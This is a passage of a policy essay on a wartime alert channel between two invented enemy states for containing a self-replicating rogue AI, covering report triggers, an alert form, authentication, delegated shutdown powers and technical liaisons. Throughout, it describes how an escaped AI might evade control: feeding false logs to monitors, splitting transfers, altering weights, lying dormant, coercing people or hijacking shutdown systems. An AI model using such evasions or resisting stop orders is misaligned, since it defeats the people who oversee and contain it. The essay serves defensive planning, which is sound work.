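The deadlines for the Centers come from two later agreements, the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) and the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990). These deadlines are of little help here, because a government knows in advance when it will launch a missile but not when an AI will escape. "Forthwith" suits an outbreak better, but a duty officer needs a specific time limit.

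### What triggers a report

American and Chinese rules already agree fairly well on what counts as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* sets the threshold at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and finds this consistent with both China's highest tier of natural disaster and California's SB 53. The two governments could adopt that definition quickly, but it would not work as a trigger for warnings, because a self-replicating AI might reach a thousand copies without hurting anyone. The framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* suits the problem better because it calls for escalation as soon as a model's weights have leaked or its developer has lost control, before anyone has confirmed harm.

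The trigger should not depend on anyone's motives either. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls the 2015 US-China agreement against stealing trade secrets "with the intent" of helping companies compete. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

Two triggers would avoid both problems, and a night-shift analyst could check either of them:

- Trigger A, for a model of unknown origin: it has started a working copy of itself on a second machine, and the owners of the machines did not permit it.
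- Trigger B, for a state's own model: its operators have ordered every copy to stop, and at least one is still running 30 minutes later.

Trigger B is meant for the armed forces. Both sides in a war may use AI agents to hack each other, and no general will agree to report an operation that is going as planned. A government can report a failed stop order without explaining what the model was for. The weakness is that a government can stay silent and pretend it is still in control, but probably no government would sign a stricter rule.

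The health regulations show how officials can decide quickly about a danger they have not yet identified. Under Annex 2, they check whether an event has a serious impact, is unusual, might spread internationally or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must report the event, even if nobody can name the disease. The timing is less suitable, because the 24-hour deadline for reporting runs only from the end of the state's assessment, for which Annex 1 allows 48 hours. Those three days are more than three times as long as an outbreak at p = 0.33 needs to reach a thousand copies. For an AI, the clock should start when an analyst confirms a trigger, and the alert should reach the neutral state within an hour.

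Such a low threshold will produce false alarms, and recipients will stop reading the alerts if too many are false. The form can limit the damage by marking an alert as provisional until the sender confirms or withdraws it. At p = 0.33, if the sender issues a provisional alert six hours before the investigation ends, it reaches the enemy when there are about a seventh as many copies as if the sender had waited.

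### A one-page alert

Under Article 5 of the nuclear convention, the information a notifying state must provide includes the time, place and nature of the accident, its "assumed or established" cause, how the release is likely to develop, and what protective measures the state has taken or planned. The word "assumed" is useful because it lets a government report its best guess at the cause without waiting for proof. The state then sends updates at intervals.

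States can borrow from several drafts written for AI. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a working draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, that sets out the minimum data for an AI incident report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommends a standard text template for the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. Neither was designed for two countries at war, which need a shorter form with more detail about proof. Arland's alert to Beskia, sent through Corvia at 04:40, might look like this (times in UTC).

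| Field | Sample entry | Step it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Real event or exercise | REAL EVENT | Authenticate |
| Number and status | Arland 4, provisional | Authenticate |
| Deliver to | Duty officer, Beskian cyber agency, at the listed number | Relay |
| Code | Envelope 17: 4409 2716 | Authenticate |
| Trigger | A: unknown model copying itself without permission | Decide to tell the enemy |
| Times | First seen 03:10; figures correct at 04:30 | Decide |
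| How to recognise it | Weights file of 54 GB with fingerprint 7c1e… (64 characters); long outgoing transfers; GPUs busy around the clock | Authenticate, act |
| How it gets in | Stolen passwords; a known flaw in remote-access software | Act |
| Known copies | 41 in Arland, at least 6 in Beskia, doubling about every two hours | Decide |
| Measures under way | Arland is disconnecting infected servers | Decide |
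| Not known | Who built the model | Authenticate |
| Public warning | Not before 10:40 | Decide |
| Acknowledge by | 05:40 | Relay |
| Remarks, 50 words at most | None | None |

The form shortens drafting because Arland's analysts and intelligence officers settled what a warning should include when they negotiated the form. It does not shorten detection. Including the fingerprint saves the most time. In the invented case, Arland left it out, and Beskia's question and the answer added two trips across the channel.

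The field that marks an alert as a real event or an exercise matters more than it appears to. In June 2008, Slovenia reported a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant on a form meant for exercises, and Austria at first took the alert for a drill.

Every label and standard answer has a number and an agreed translation, so only the remarks need a translator. A short glossary defines the technical terms. The most important is probably "copy", which could mean a weights file on a disk or a running model. The sender may leave the count of copies in the enemy's country blank, because giving it would reveal how much the sender can see of enemy networks.

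The number of copies and the doubling time are more useful to the recipients of a warning than a severity grade, and the recipients can work out the rest themselves. Adding a grade would also take up the two sides' time. A Chinese standard described in *AI Safety in China #23* sorts AI incidents into four levels according to the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the social harm. Nobody can estimate the last two in the first hours of an outbreak.

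The form also has no space for a request, which Arland would send afterwards on a separate form.

### Codes and forwarding

Corvia's duty officer has to establish within minutes who sent the alert, without knowing anything about AI. Sealed codes make this possible. Each government gives Corvia a stack of numbered envelopes, each containing a different eight-digit code, and keeps a list of the codes. Arland writes the next unused code and its envelope number on the alert. The duty officer opens that envelope and checks that the codes match. A forger would have one chance in 100 million of guessing the code.

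An envelope code does not protect the rest of the page, so someone who intercepted the alert could keep the code and change the fingerprint. A digital signature prevents this. Arland calculates the signature from the full text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it in seconds. The check fails if a single character has changed. Arland deposits the public key with Corvia, which passes it to Beskia. Corvia could misuse the envelopes but could not forge a signature. Arland would have to keep the secret key on a machine that never goes online, because an AI that stole the key could send Beskia a convincing message that the danger was over. The envelopes remain as a backup if nobody trusts the computers.

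Both methods prove who sent the alert but not that it is true. Beskia's own staff have to check that by searching for the file. Finding it would confirm the central claim, but a failed search proves little, since the AI may have altered its weights, so the form also describes how the AI behaves.

Corvia then forwards the page exactly as it arrived, without the softening that diplomats are good at, because a summary that drops a file size or rounds a time makes the search harder. The staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work under a similar restriction. According to a description hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Centers transmit full texts and graphics rapidly by satellite but are not meant to manage crises. Corvia's cover note needs only the time of receipt, the result of the code check, the time of forwarding and the name of the person who took delivery.

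The alert should be plain text with no links or attachments, because Beskia would be unwise to open them. It should also go straight to the cyber agency. The Vienna Convention requires the host's agreement to this, which the procedure can record.

### When nobody answers

An acknowledgement should mean only that the alert has arrived and is readable. If it implied that Beskia accepted the warning or admitted having infected machines, the duty officer would need a minister's permission to send it. In the sample, Beskia has an hour to acknowledge the alert from the moment Arland hands over the page. If it doesn't, Corvia tries a reserve contact for another 30 minutes. If there is still no acknowledgement, Corvia tells Arland whether it failed to deliver the alert, in which case Arland needs another route, or delivered it and heard nothing, in which case Beskia may have chosen not to reply.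 During those 90 minutes, the number of copies grows by about 60% at p = 0.33 and 2.7-fold at p = 0.81.

The agreement must also define what silence means. Beskia's silence should only free Arland to move to the public warning early. It should not count as consent to anything, least of all to Arland's hackers cleaning Beskian servers, or as proof that Beskia released the AI. A government that knows this in advance can stay silent without provoking a reprisal, but the prospect of an early public warning gives it a reason to reply.

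A state that should send an alert may stay silent. In October 2017 monitoring stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium in the air. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no state has ever given notice of an accident. The health regulations handle such silence better, because the WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. The government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China provided information on 3 January, after the deadline. An AI procedure should therefore include a query form, on which either enemy or the neutral can send a model's fingerprint and ask whether the recipient has lost control of that model.

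These procedures fail if the telephone number is out of date. Under Article 7 of the nuclear accident convention, each state names a contact point that is available continuously, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps the list current. States add their contacts to the UN cyber directory voluntarily, and UN staff periodically send those contacts test messages. No government seems to have said publicly that it used the directory in a serious incident.

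The closest public case involves the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use for cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message through them warning Moscow not to interfere in the presidential election. The message arrived, but sending an accusation over a technical line does not make it easier to answer, and the reply was noncommittal.

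### The IAPS proposal in wartime

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh at IAPS designed the fullest plan for AI alerts between rivals, intended for peacetime relations between the United States and China. They want the channel to be narrow, voluntary and civilian, and to carry facts without imposing enforceable commitments. They suggest it might copy the staffing of the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A three-tier framework would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it operates in each case.

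The tiers draw on the distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers. Information sharing is continuous and depends on relationships, so a war would probably end most of it. A report is a formal notice that a qualifying incident has occurred, and a neutral state can pass one between enemies who have no other contact. A joint response is harder to conduct through a neutral state because each side has to adjust to what the other is doing, and each adjustment requires another relayed message.

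Keeping the channel narrow works at least as well in wartime as in peacetime. So does keeping attribution out of it, which is why the sample alert has no field for blame. Sending routine traffic also works in wartime, provided that the neutral state handles some of it, so that its staff know the form before they need it.

Three other features would need changing:

- Voluntary notification would send Arland's ministers back to arguing about whether to tell the enemy. Joining can be voluntary, but once a trigger has been met, the alert should go out unless a named minister stops it.
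- Civilian hosts may have lost control of important networks to the military by then. The civilian agency can still receive the alert, but it needs a standing arrangement to copy it to the armed forces.
- Elmgren and Koh define an incident as one that endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. Officials could debate for hours whether quiet copying qualifies. Triggers A and B leave less to debate.

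A related plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing body modeled on the two countries' maritime military talks. The body would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Much of this work would have to be done before a war. Only the notices would have to continue during one, but they would depend on definitions that the two sides could hardly negotiate while fighting.

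### Would an enemy keep to it?

Governments often suspend agreements when relations collapse, sometimes even agreements about a shared danger. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended even its climate talks with the United States. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials with experience of such talks to rate twelve AI safety topics, and they gave only two better than even odds of a productive dialogue.

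Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, a year into its invasion of Ukraine. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty, on matters such as the movement of missiles and bombers. Russia later stopped sending these notifications, and the United States withheld its own from June 2023. Neither side had resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026.

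However, Russia promised in 2023 to keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. In late March a deputy foreign minister appeared to say that these notices had ended too, but he clarified the next day that they would continue. The United States also kept sending launch notices. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said that Russia's risk reduction centre had warned Washington about 30 minutes beforehand, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had been notified shortly before the launch. The 1988 agreement covers only longer-range missiles, so Russia may have had no duty to send the warning.

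The notices that survived were short and protected the sender, because a missile that surprises the other side's radar operators could start a nuclear war. The notices that stopped had helped each side check the other's arsenal, so withholding them hurt the enemy. Like a launch notice, an AI alert tells the enemy that something alarming is not an attack. But American satellites would have seen a Russian missile anyway, whereas Beskia may know nothing about Arland's infected servers until Arland reports them. Arland would therefore be more tempted than Russia was to stay silent.

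The United States and Russia were also not at war with each other. The best evidence for states that are at war comes from Ukraine's nuclear plants. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine told the IAEA that armed forces had seized the Chernobyl site. Within a week, Russia told the agency that its troops controlled the area around the Zaporizhzhia plant. The agency published both reports. Each government was partly arguing its own case, but both kept reporting to a third party that their enemy also used.

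An AI procedure is more likely to succeed if it leaves out any benefit a government could gain by withholding. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls and access to American models out of the negotiations for much the same reason. The grain agreements of 2022 show the risk of including such benefits. They depended on both sides gaining something, and Russia left after a year, complaining that it had not received its share.

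The text can also state that suspending other agreements does not suspend this one, and require long notice of withdrawal, such as the twelve months in the agreement on strategic exercises. A government at war can ignore such clauses, but its duty officers will probably go on answering until someone orders them to stop, so habit may matter more than the text. The United States once shared with the Soviet Union the technology for nuclear locks, which prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes that success partly to a history of earlier contact, and finds that the lack of one impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

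## Authority to act before leaders decide

A standing procedure could bring Arland's alert to the head of Beskia's cyber agency within an hour, but she would still have to wake a minister before disconnecting anything. If her leaders took 15 hours to answer, each copy running when the alert arrived would have become about 116 copies by then, at p = 0.33. Pre-delegated authority removes most of that wait. Leaders decide before any crisis which actions an alert justifies. The official who receives an alert then takes them at once, and the leaders need to step in only to stop those actions.

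The document that grants the authority can be short. It has to settle six things:

- Who may act. It names a post rather than a person, with enough deputies that one is always on duty.
- What the trigger is. The alert must carry a valid code and signature.
- Which actions the official may take. Anything missing from the list still needs a minister.
- How long the authority lasts. Since leaders who communicate by courier might need 15 to 19 hours, a limit of 12 hours would run out before they answered. A limit of 24 hours would leave some margin.
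- Whom the official must inform, and how soon.
- Who can revoke the authority, and how they prove their identity.

The decision then takes only as long as the official needs to check the alert and choose an action. If that takes half an hour, the number of copies grows by about 17%.

If every measure lapsed after the 24 hours, an AI with access to the schedule could lie dormant for a day and start again. A reasonable compromise would let the disruptive measures lapse unless a minister renews them, but keep machines where staff have found a copy disconnected until someone has cleaned them.

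### From saving logs to cutting links

The list should run from the least disruptive actions to the most disruptive, and the more disruptive ones should require more evidence and approval from a more senior official. Beskia's list might look like this.

| Action | Who could order it | Evidence needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and search for the model's files | Duty officer at the cyber agency | A valid alert | Storage and staff time |
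| 2. Isolate named data centres | Head of the cyber agency | A valid alert, and signs of a copy at each site | Customers of those sites lose service |
| 3. Block or slow large outbound transfers nationwide | Heads of the cyber agency and the telecoms regulator, jointly | Running copies at several unrelated sites | Backups and other bulk transfers stall |
| 4. Cut network links | A minister, or a named deputy if no minister answers within an hour | Copies still multiplying despite the transfer limit | Payments, deliveries and some medical services may fail |

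Preserving logs harms nobody, but it can't wait, because many systems overwrite their logs and an intruder may delete or forge them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent that feeds false logs to the firm running it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Beskia should therefore also save the records of network operators, which an agent on a hijacked server would find harder to alter.

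Isolating a data centre means closing its outside connections but leaving the power on, so investigators can still examine the running model and technicians can reconnect the site quickly if the alert was false. A list of named large data centres will miss some of the places where a copy could run. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so these places are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

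A limit on large transfers applies even to sites nobody has found yet. Suppose both countries hold outgoing transfers to 100 Mbit/s when 100 copies are running, and each copy has to move 27 to 54 GB of weights. At p = 0.33, the outbreak would then take 12 to 16 hours, instead of 7.3, to reach 1,000 copies. That would nearly cover the 15 to 19 hours leaders might take to decide on something more drastic. A delegated action that cannot end the outbreak can still be worth taking if it keeps the number of copies manageable until leaders answer. An AI could try to evade the limit by splitting the file into many small transfers, so operators would have to cap the total each machine sends.

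Cutting links is much harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that blocking every path to a facility means reaching many private companies, and missing even one path is a problem. Cutting a country's international links would also not stop the copies inside it from spreading there. And Beskia would have to exempt its connection to Corvia, or it would cut off the channel through which the two enemies were coordinating.

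Cutting grid power is deliberately left off the list. Colgan and colleagues put it last on their six-rung ladder of responses because it is the most costly and least precise. It may not even work, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

### Nobody can delegate a power they lack

In the United States, the law is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that an AI might copy itself elsewhere before a court order took effect. A president who wanted a duty officer to isolate data centres within half an hour would first need a statute,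 or contracts in which the operators agreed in advance to obey.

Legislators have begun to propose such powers. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. In Britain, a clause in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give a cabinet minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The powers are intended for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according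 to Computer Weekly. Lord Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports.

These proposals would supply the missing legal power but leave much of the delay. Each gives the decision to a cabinet-level politician, who may be asleep or out of reach, and the American bill also requires consulting two more people. Like California's SB 53, the proposals might miss an AI that was quietly copying itself. The American bill's switch would also do little against an open-weight model on stolen machines, because the developer would not control those copies.

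Critics of the bills want them to specify much of what a delegation must specify. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Bureau of AI adds in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that a shutdown procedure needs testing. It noted in late November that none of the recent Californian and federal proposals it examined had become law.

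Companies can act faster on their own machines. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This goes further than delegating authority to an official, because no human would have to approve the shutdown.

Governments should be more cautious about removing people from the decision. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, and deliberate, authorised escalation against an AI that is working to escape control. A self-replicating AI that resists shutdown calls for the second method. Pre-delegation falls between the two, because leaders make the political choice early but an official still judges each case. Gruetzemacher considers automatic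 triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could itself be a disaster.

### Three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, finds little promise in three drastic measures that a government with nothing prepared might be tempted to try. The United States could conceivably carry them out quickly, without other countries' help and with worldwide effect. The paper finds all three doubtful even when an AI already threatens the survival of the government or of humanity.

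**Specialised AI tools.** One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would track the rogue AI down and delete it. Both would have to break into the same machines as their target. A hunter would be hard to control, because giving it enough independence to win might let it escape too, while restraining it strongly might make it lose. Its owners could give it whole data centres, a clear advantage over a rogue AI that had to find hardware wherever it could. Vermeer thinks such tools are the most likely of the three to work, but calls them highly speculative. Between countries at war they have a further drawback, because the enemy would see another self-replicating program breaking into its computers.

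**A worldwide internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The large carriers that form the internet's backbone could all withdraw the routes they announce to other networks. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American. But other computers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, by which time even the slower outbreak would have passed 1,000 copies. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
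- Crews could disconnect the physical equipment. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks join, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

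**High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would create a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody can predict the damage without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the AI, leaving people less able to fight whatever remained of it. To other nuclear states, the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear attack. A country already at war with the United States would have even less reason to believe any other explanation.

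Vermeer concludes that governments would have to rely heavily on rapid action with partners, and that planning before a crisis would make more options available. The paper deliberately excludes local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre. Most of the measures on Beskia's list are of this kind, and those are the ones an official can reverse.

### How sure must an official be?

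An alert may be mistaken or a lie, so the official needs a rule for acting without certainty. Let P be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that acting now would avoid compared with waiting for the leaders, and C the cost of a shutdown that turns out to be needless. Acting is right if

P × L > C

If C = 2 and L = 100 (invented figures), the official should act whenever the alert has more than a 2% chance of being real.

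This version slightly overstates the case for waiting. The official pays for a needless shutdown only if the alert is false, which has a probability of 1 − P, so the exact condition is PL > (1 − P)C. Rearranged, it becomes

P > C / (L + C)

For the same figures, the threshold is 1.96% instead of 2%. The difference matters only when L is small.

L depends mainly on how long the leaders would have taken to decide. Suppose the loss is proportional to the number of extra copies made while the official waits, scaled so that a 15-hour delay causes a loss of 100. At p = 0.33 with 54-minute hops, the exact rule gives these thresholds for an action that itself causes a loss of 2.

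| Delay avoided | Loss avoided (L) | Act if the chance that the alert is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.4 | 59% |
| 6 hours | 5 | 29% |
| 9 hours | 14 | 12% |
| 12 hours | 38 | 5% |
| 15 hours | 100 | 2% |
| 18 hours | 260 | 0.8% |

If the leaders can answer within three hours, the official should usually telephone them and wait, unless the alert is more likely true than false. If they are in hiding and reachable only by courier, even a weak alert justifies acting without them. Delegating authority therefore helps most in governments like Iran's in 2026, which may also be the least willing to do it.

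The calculation also shows why the list is graded. If cutting network links did 50 units of harm on the same scale and avoided the same loss of 100, the official would have to be at least 33% sure. Saving logs does so little harm that almost any authentic alert justifies it. In practice, each action avoids a different part of the loss, so each needs its own L.

The smooth growth in the table is a simplification. L stops rising when suitable machines run out. It could also jump, because Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. P is even harder to estimate because there is no history of such alerts. Officials could start with a guess and revise it as real alerts and false alarms accumulate.

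A low threshold can expose officials to blame for following the rule. If 5% of alerts are real, an official who acts on every one will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Those 19 needless shutdowns cost 38 in total, while the one real case saves 100, so the official has done the right thing. But a newspaper or a minister may well disagree after the fourth or fifth false alarm. The delegation of authority should protect officials who follow the rule, because otherwise they will wait for permission before acting.

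### What happened when others delegated

President Eisenhower faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, because a Soviet strike could have killed him or cut his communications before he gave an order. In May 1957 he authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if they had no time to reach him. Detailed instructions followed in 1959.

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. The arrangement was still in place in October 1968, when President Johnson's advisers described the instructions to him. If the president was missing or out of contact during an attack, they required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even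 if the attack was conventional. Johnson approved narrower instructions. No commander ever used the authority, but a dangerous mistake had stayed in the instructions for years, probably because so few people could read them. Authority delegated for AI emergencies should expire every year or two unless leaders reread the terms and renew them.

One false alarm from those years supports leaving the judgement to a person. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and its computers reported a Soviet missile attack. Officers at the air defence headquarters doubted the report, partly because Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. An automatic rule based only on radar data could not have taken that into account.

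The delegation of cyber operations in 2018 is a closer example. A 2012 directive had required a long review by several agencies, and often the president's approval, for significant American operations. In August 2018 President Trump replaced that directive with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which let the president delegate defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. That November, on the day of the midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet access of a Russian company known for online propaganda. The command's leader, General Paul Nakasone, later told Congress that it had carried out more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 elections.

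Most of the record is secret, so nobody outside government can count the mistakes. The most worrying public report is a June 2019 New York Times story that officials had hesitated to brief Trump in detail on operations inside Russia's power grid, partly because he might countermand them. Trump denied the story. If it was accurate, the people with delegated power were withholding information the president needed to revoke that power. An official who has no part in the action should therefore be responsible for informing leaders.

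Stock exchanges have automated a similar decision. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halt all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

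China's stock-market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended the day. The two limits were so close that investors who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. A rogue AI that learned the thresholds on Beskia's list could likewise rush to copy itself before the transfer limit took effect. Keeping the thresholds secret would help, but the enemy has to know them for the two sides to act together.

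Power grids use the fastest breakers. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and relays disconnect blocks of customers before the whole system fails. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several generators after a lightning strike. The frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. The network companies restored power to all of them within about 45 minutes. But the relays had also disconnected Newcastle Airport, and some trains shut down because of the low frequency and needed a technician to restart them. An official who isolates a data centre may also cause unexpected disruption, because the people who drew up the list of data centres will not know everything that depends on each one.

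Breakers can also work for one kind of failure and be useless for another. On 28 April 2025, relays disconnected customers in Spain and Portugal but could not prevent a blackout of both countries. The failure had begun with excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further.

Grid frequency and share prices are much better triggers than an alert from an enemy, because many instruments measure them continuously and a hostile government would find them hard to fake. For an AI outbreak, only the first action on Beskia's list has small enough downsides to automate in response to a valid alert.

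### Keeping control, and keeping the enemy out

Leaders will worry about losing political control. They can revoke the authority, but if they can send orders only by courier, the cancellation might arrive 15 hours late. The time limit and the closed list are more important safeguards because they work even when nobody can reach the leaders. Leaders are also more likely to have read the list if it is short.

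"Reversible" needs a narrow meaning too, because technicians can reconnect a data centre in minutes but can't undo a cancelled surgery or a missed air-raid warning. Hospitals, emergency services and air defence should therefore be exempt from isolation unless a minister agrees, even though an AI might hide there. Waiting isn't reversible either, since new copies may lie dormant where nobody can find them.

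An enemy might send false alerts to make Beskia switch off its own computers. The list limits the damage, because an authentic alert by itself allows officials only to save logs and search their systems. Arland could try to plant a copy in a Beskian data centre and then report it, but hackers with that much access could probably disable the site directly. Beskia could also cap the share of its computing capacity that officials may isolate without a minister's approval.

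Repeated lying would also be self-defeating. At C = 2 and L = 100, 51 false alerts for every real one would push P just below the threshold, and Beskia would stop acting on Arland's alerts without further proof. Arland would then have no quick way to get help with a real outbreak. That may not deter a government that expects to win the war next week and needs to deceive Beskia only once, which is another reason for the cap.

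The shutdown system would attract hackers. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the general case against kill switches in its title. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI might compromise the computers that carry a shutdown order, or persuade or coerce the people who would give it. Beskia can reduce both risks by having an official telephone each operator, who calls back on a known number before a technician disconnects the equipment by hand. This adds minutes and limits how many sites Beskia can isolate in an hour. Because an AI may be able to imitate a voice, the official and the operator would also need a shared password on paper.

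Gruetzemacher proposes that a compromised breaker disconnect by default. That is sensible for a single laboratory, but in wartime enemy hackers could shut down a data centre just by damaging its breaker. For national networks, a human should probably decide whether to disconnect.

Automatic rules on both sides could also trigger each other. Suppose Arland cuts its international links to contain the AI. An attacker might do the same to protect its networks before a strike, so Beskian officers raise their forces' readiness. Arland sees those forces move and raises its own forces' readiness. This could all happen while both leaders are asleep, without either government deciding to escalate.

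Three restrictions would make this less likely. Officials may act only on equipment in their own country. They need evidence of copies at home for any action beyond saving logs and searching, so nothing the enemy does or reports can trigger a disconnection by itself. The delegation gives them no authority over military forces. These limits also let officials act before anyone knows who built the AI. In the RAND exercise in which Smith and colleagues simulated a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, proper attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response, but officials don't need it to isolate a domestic data centre.

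Matched action makes the arrangement more attractive to both sides. Arland and Beskia would agree that if an outbreak is confirmed in both countries, each will limit large transfers within the same hour and for the same number of hours. Both would face the disruption, so neither would gain an advantage by leaving the other to contain the AI alone. They could check part of this from outside. Companies that monitor internet routing would see cut links within minutes, and a test transfer to a server in the other country would show whether the limit was working. Isolating a single data centre is harder to verify, and matching the number of sites would be uneven if Arland had ten times as many as Beskia. They could instead match the share of capacity that each isolates, but each would then have to tell the enemy roughly how much capacity it has.

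## Posting technical staff permanently with the neutral

Beskia's list lets the head of its cyber agency isolate a data centre only if there are signs of a copy of the AI inside. Suppose her staff search for the fingerprint in Arland's alert and find nothing. Either the AI has altered its weights or the alert is false, and the Corvian diplomat who delivered it can't tell her which. She needs to question an engineer, and a technical liaison is an engineer already stationed at the channel.

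### What a liaison does

A technical liaison reads the alert as soon as it arrives and catches mistakes. If an alert gave ten minutes as the time for a 54 GB model to cross a 100 Mbit/s connection, a liaison would know this was wrong, because the transfer takes 72 minutes, while a diplomat would pass the mistake on. Karson and Koh note that the crisis lines between Washington and Beijing also lack specialists who can judge how serious an AI incident is.

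A liaison also knows what to ask. Large models usually come as several files, and if an AI alters one, the others still match their old fingerprints, so Beskia should ask for the fingerprints of all the files. An AI could also store its weights at lower precision to fit smaller machines. That would change every fingerprint but not the number and shape of the model's layers, which engineers can search for instead. Beskia will also want to know whether cleaned machines have been reinfected and which attempts to stop the AI have failed.

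Two enemies may each hold a list of network indicators, such as the internet addresses an intruder uses, and want to find the entries they share without revealing the rest. File fingerprints are fairly safe to exchange, since nobody can reconstruct an unknown file from one. Fingerprinting doesn't hide the older type of internet address (IPv4), because a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. Liaisons could instead load both lists onto an offline computer that shows only the shared entries, and wipe it afterwards.

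The staff's last duty is to tell the home capital in plain words what is at stake. A minister will find "Six of our machines are infected, and there will be about fifty in six hours" more useful than a page of file names.

Suppose Beskia has four follow-up questions, and each takes an hour to go through diplomats and back but ten minutes through liaisons (invented figures). The liaisons would save 3 hours 20 minutes, during which the number of copies would grow about threefold at p = 0.33 and ninefold at p = 0.81. If leaders then need 15 hours to decide, the total time falls only from 19 hours to 15 hours 40 minutes. If an official with delegated authority decides in half an hour, it falls from 4 hours 30 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes. Liaisons are therefore much more useful once leaders have delegated some authority.

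### Three ways to staff the post

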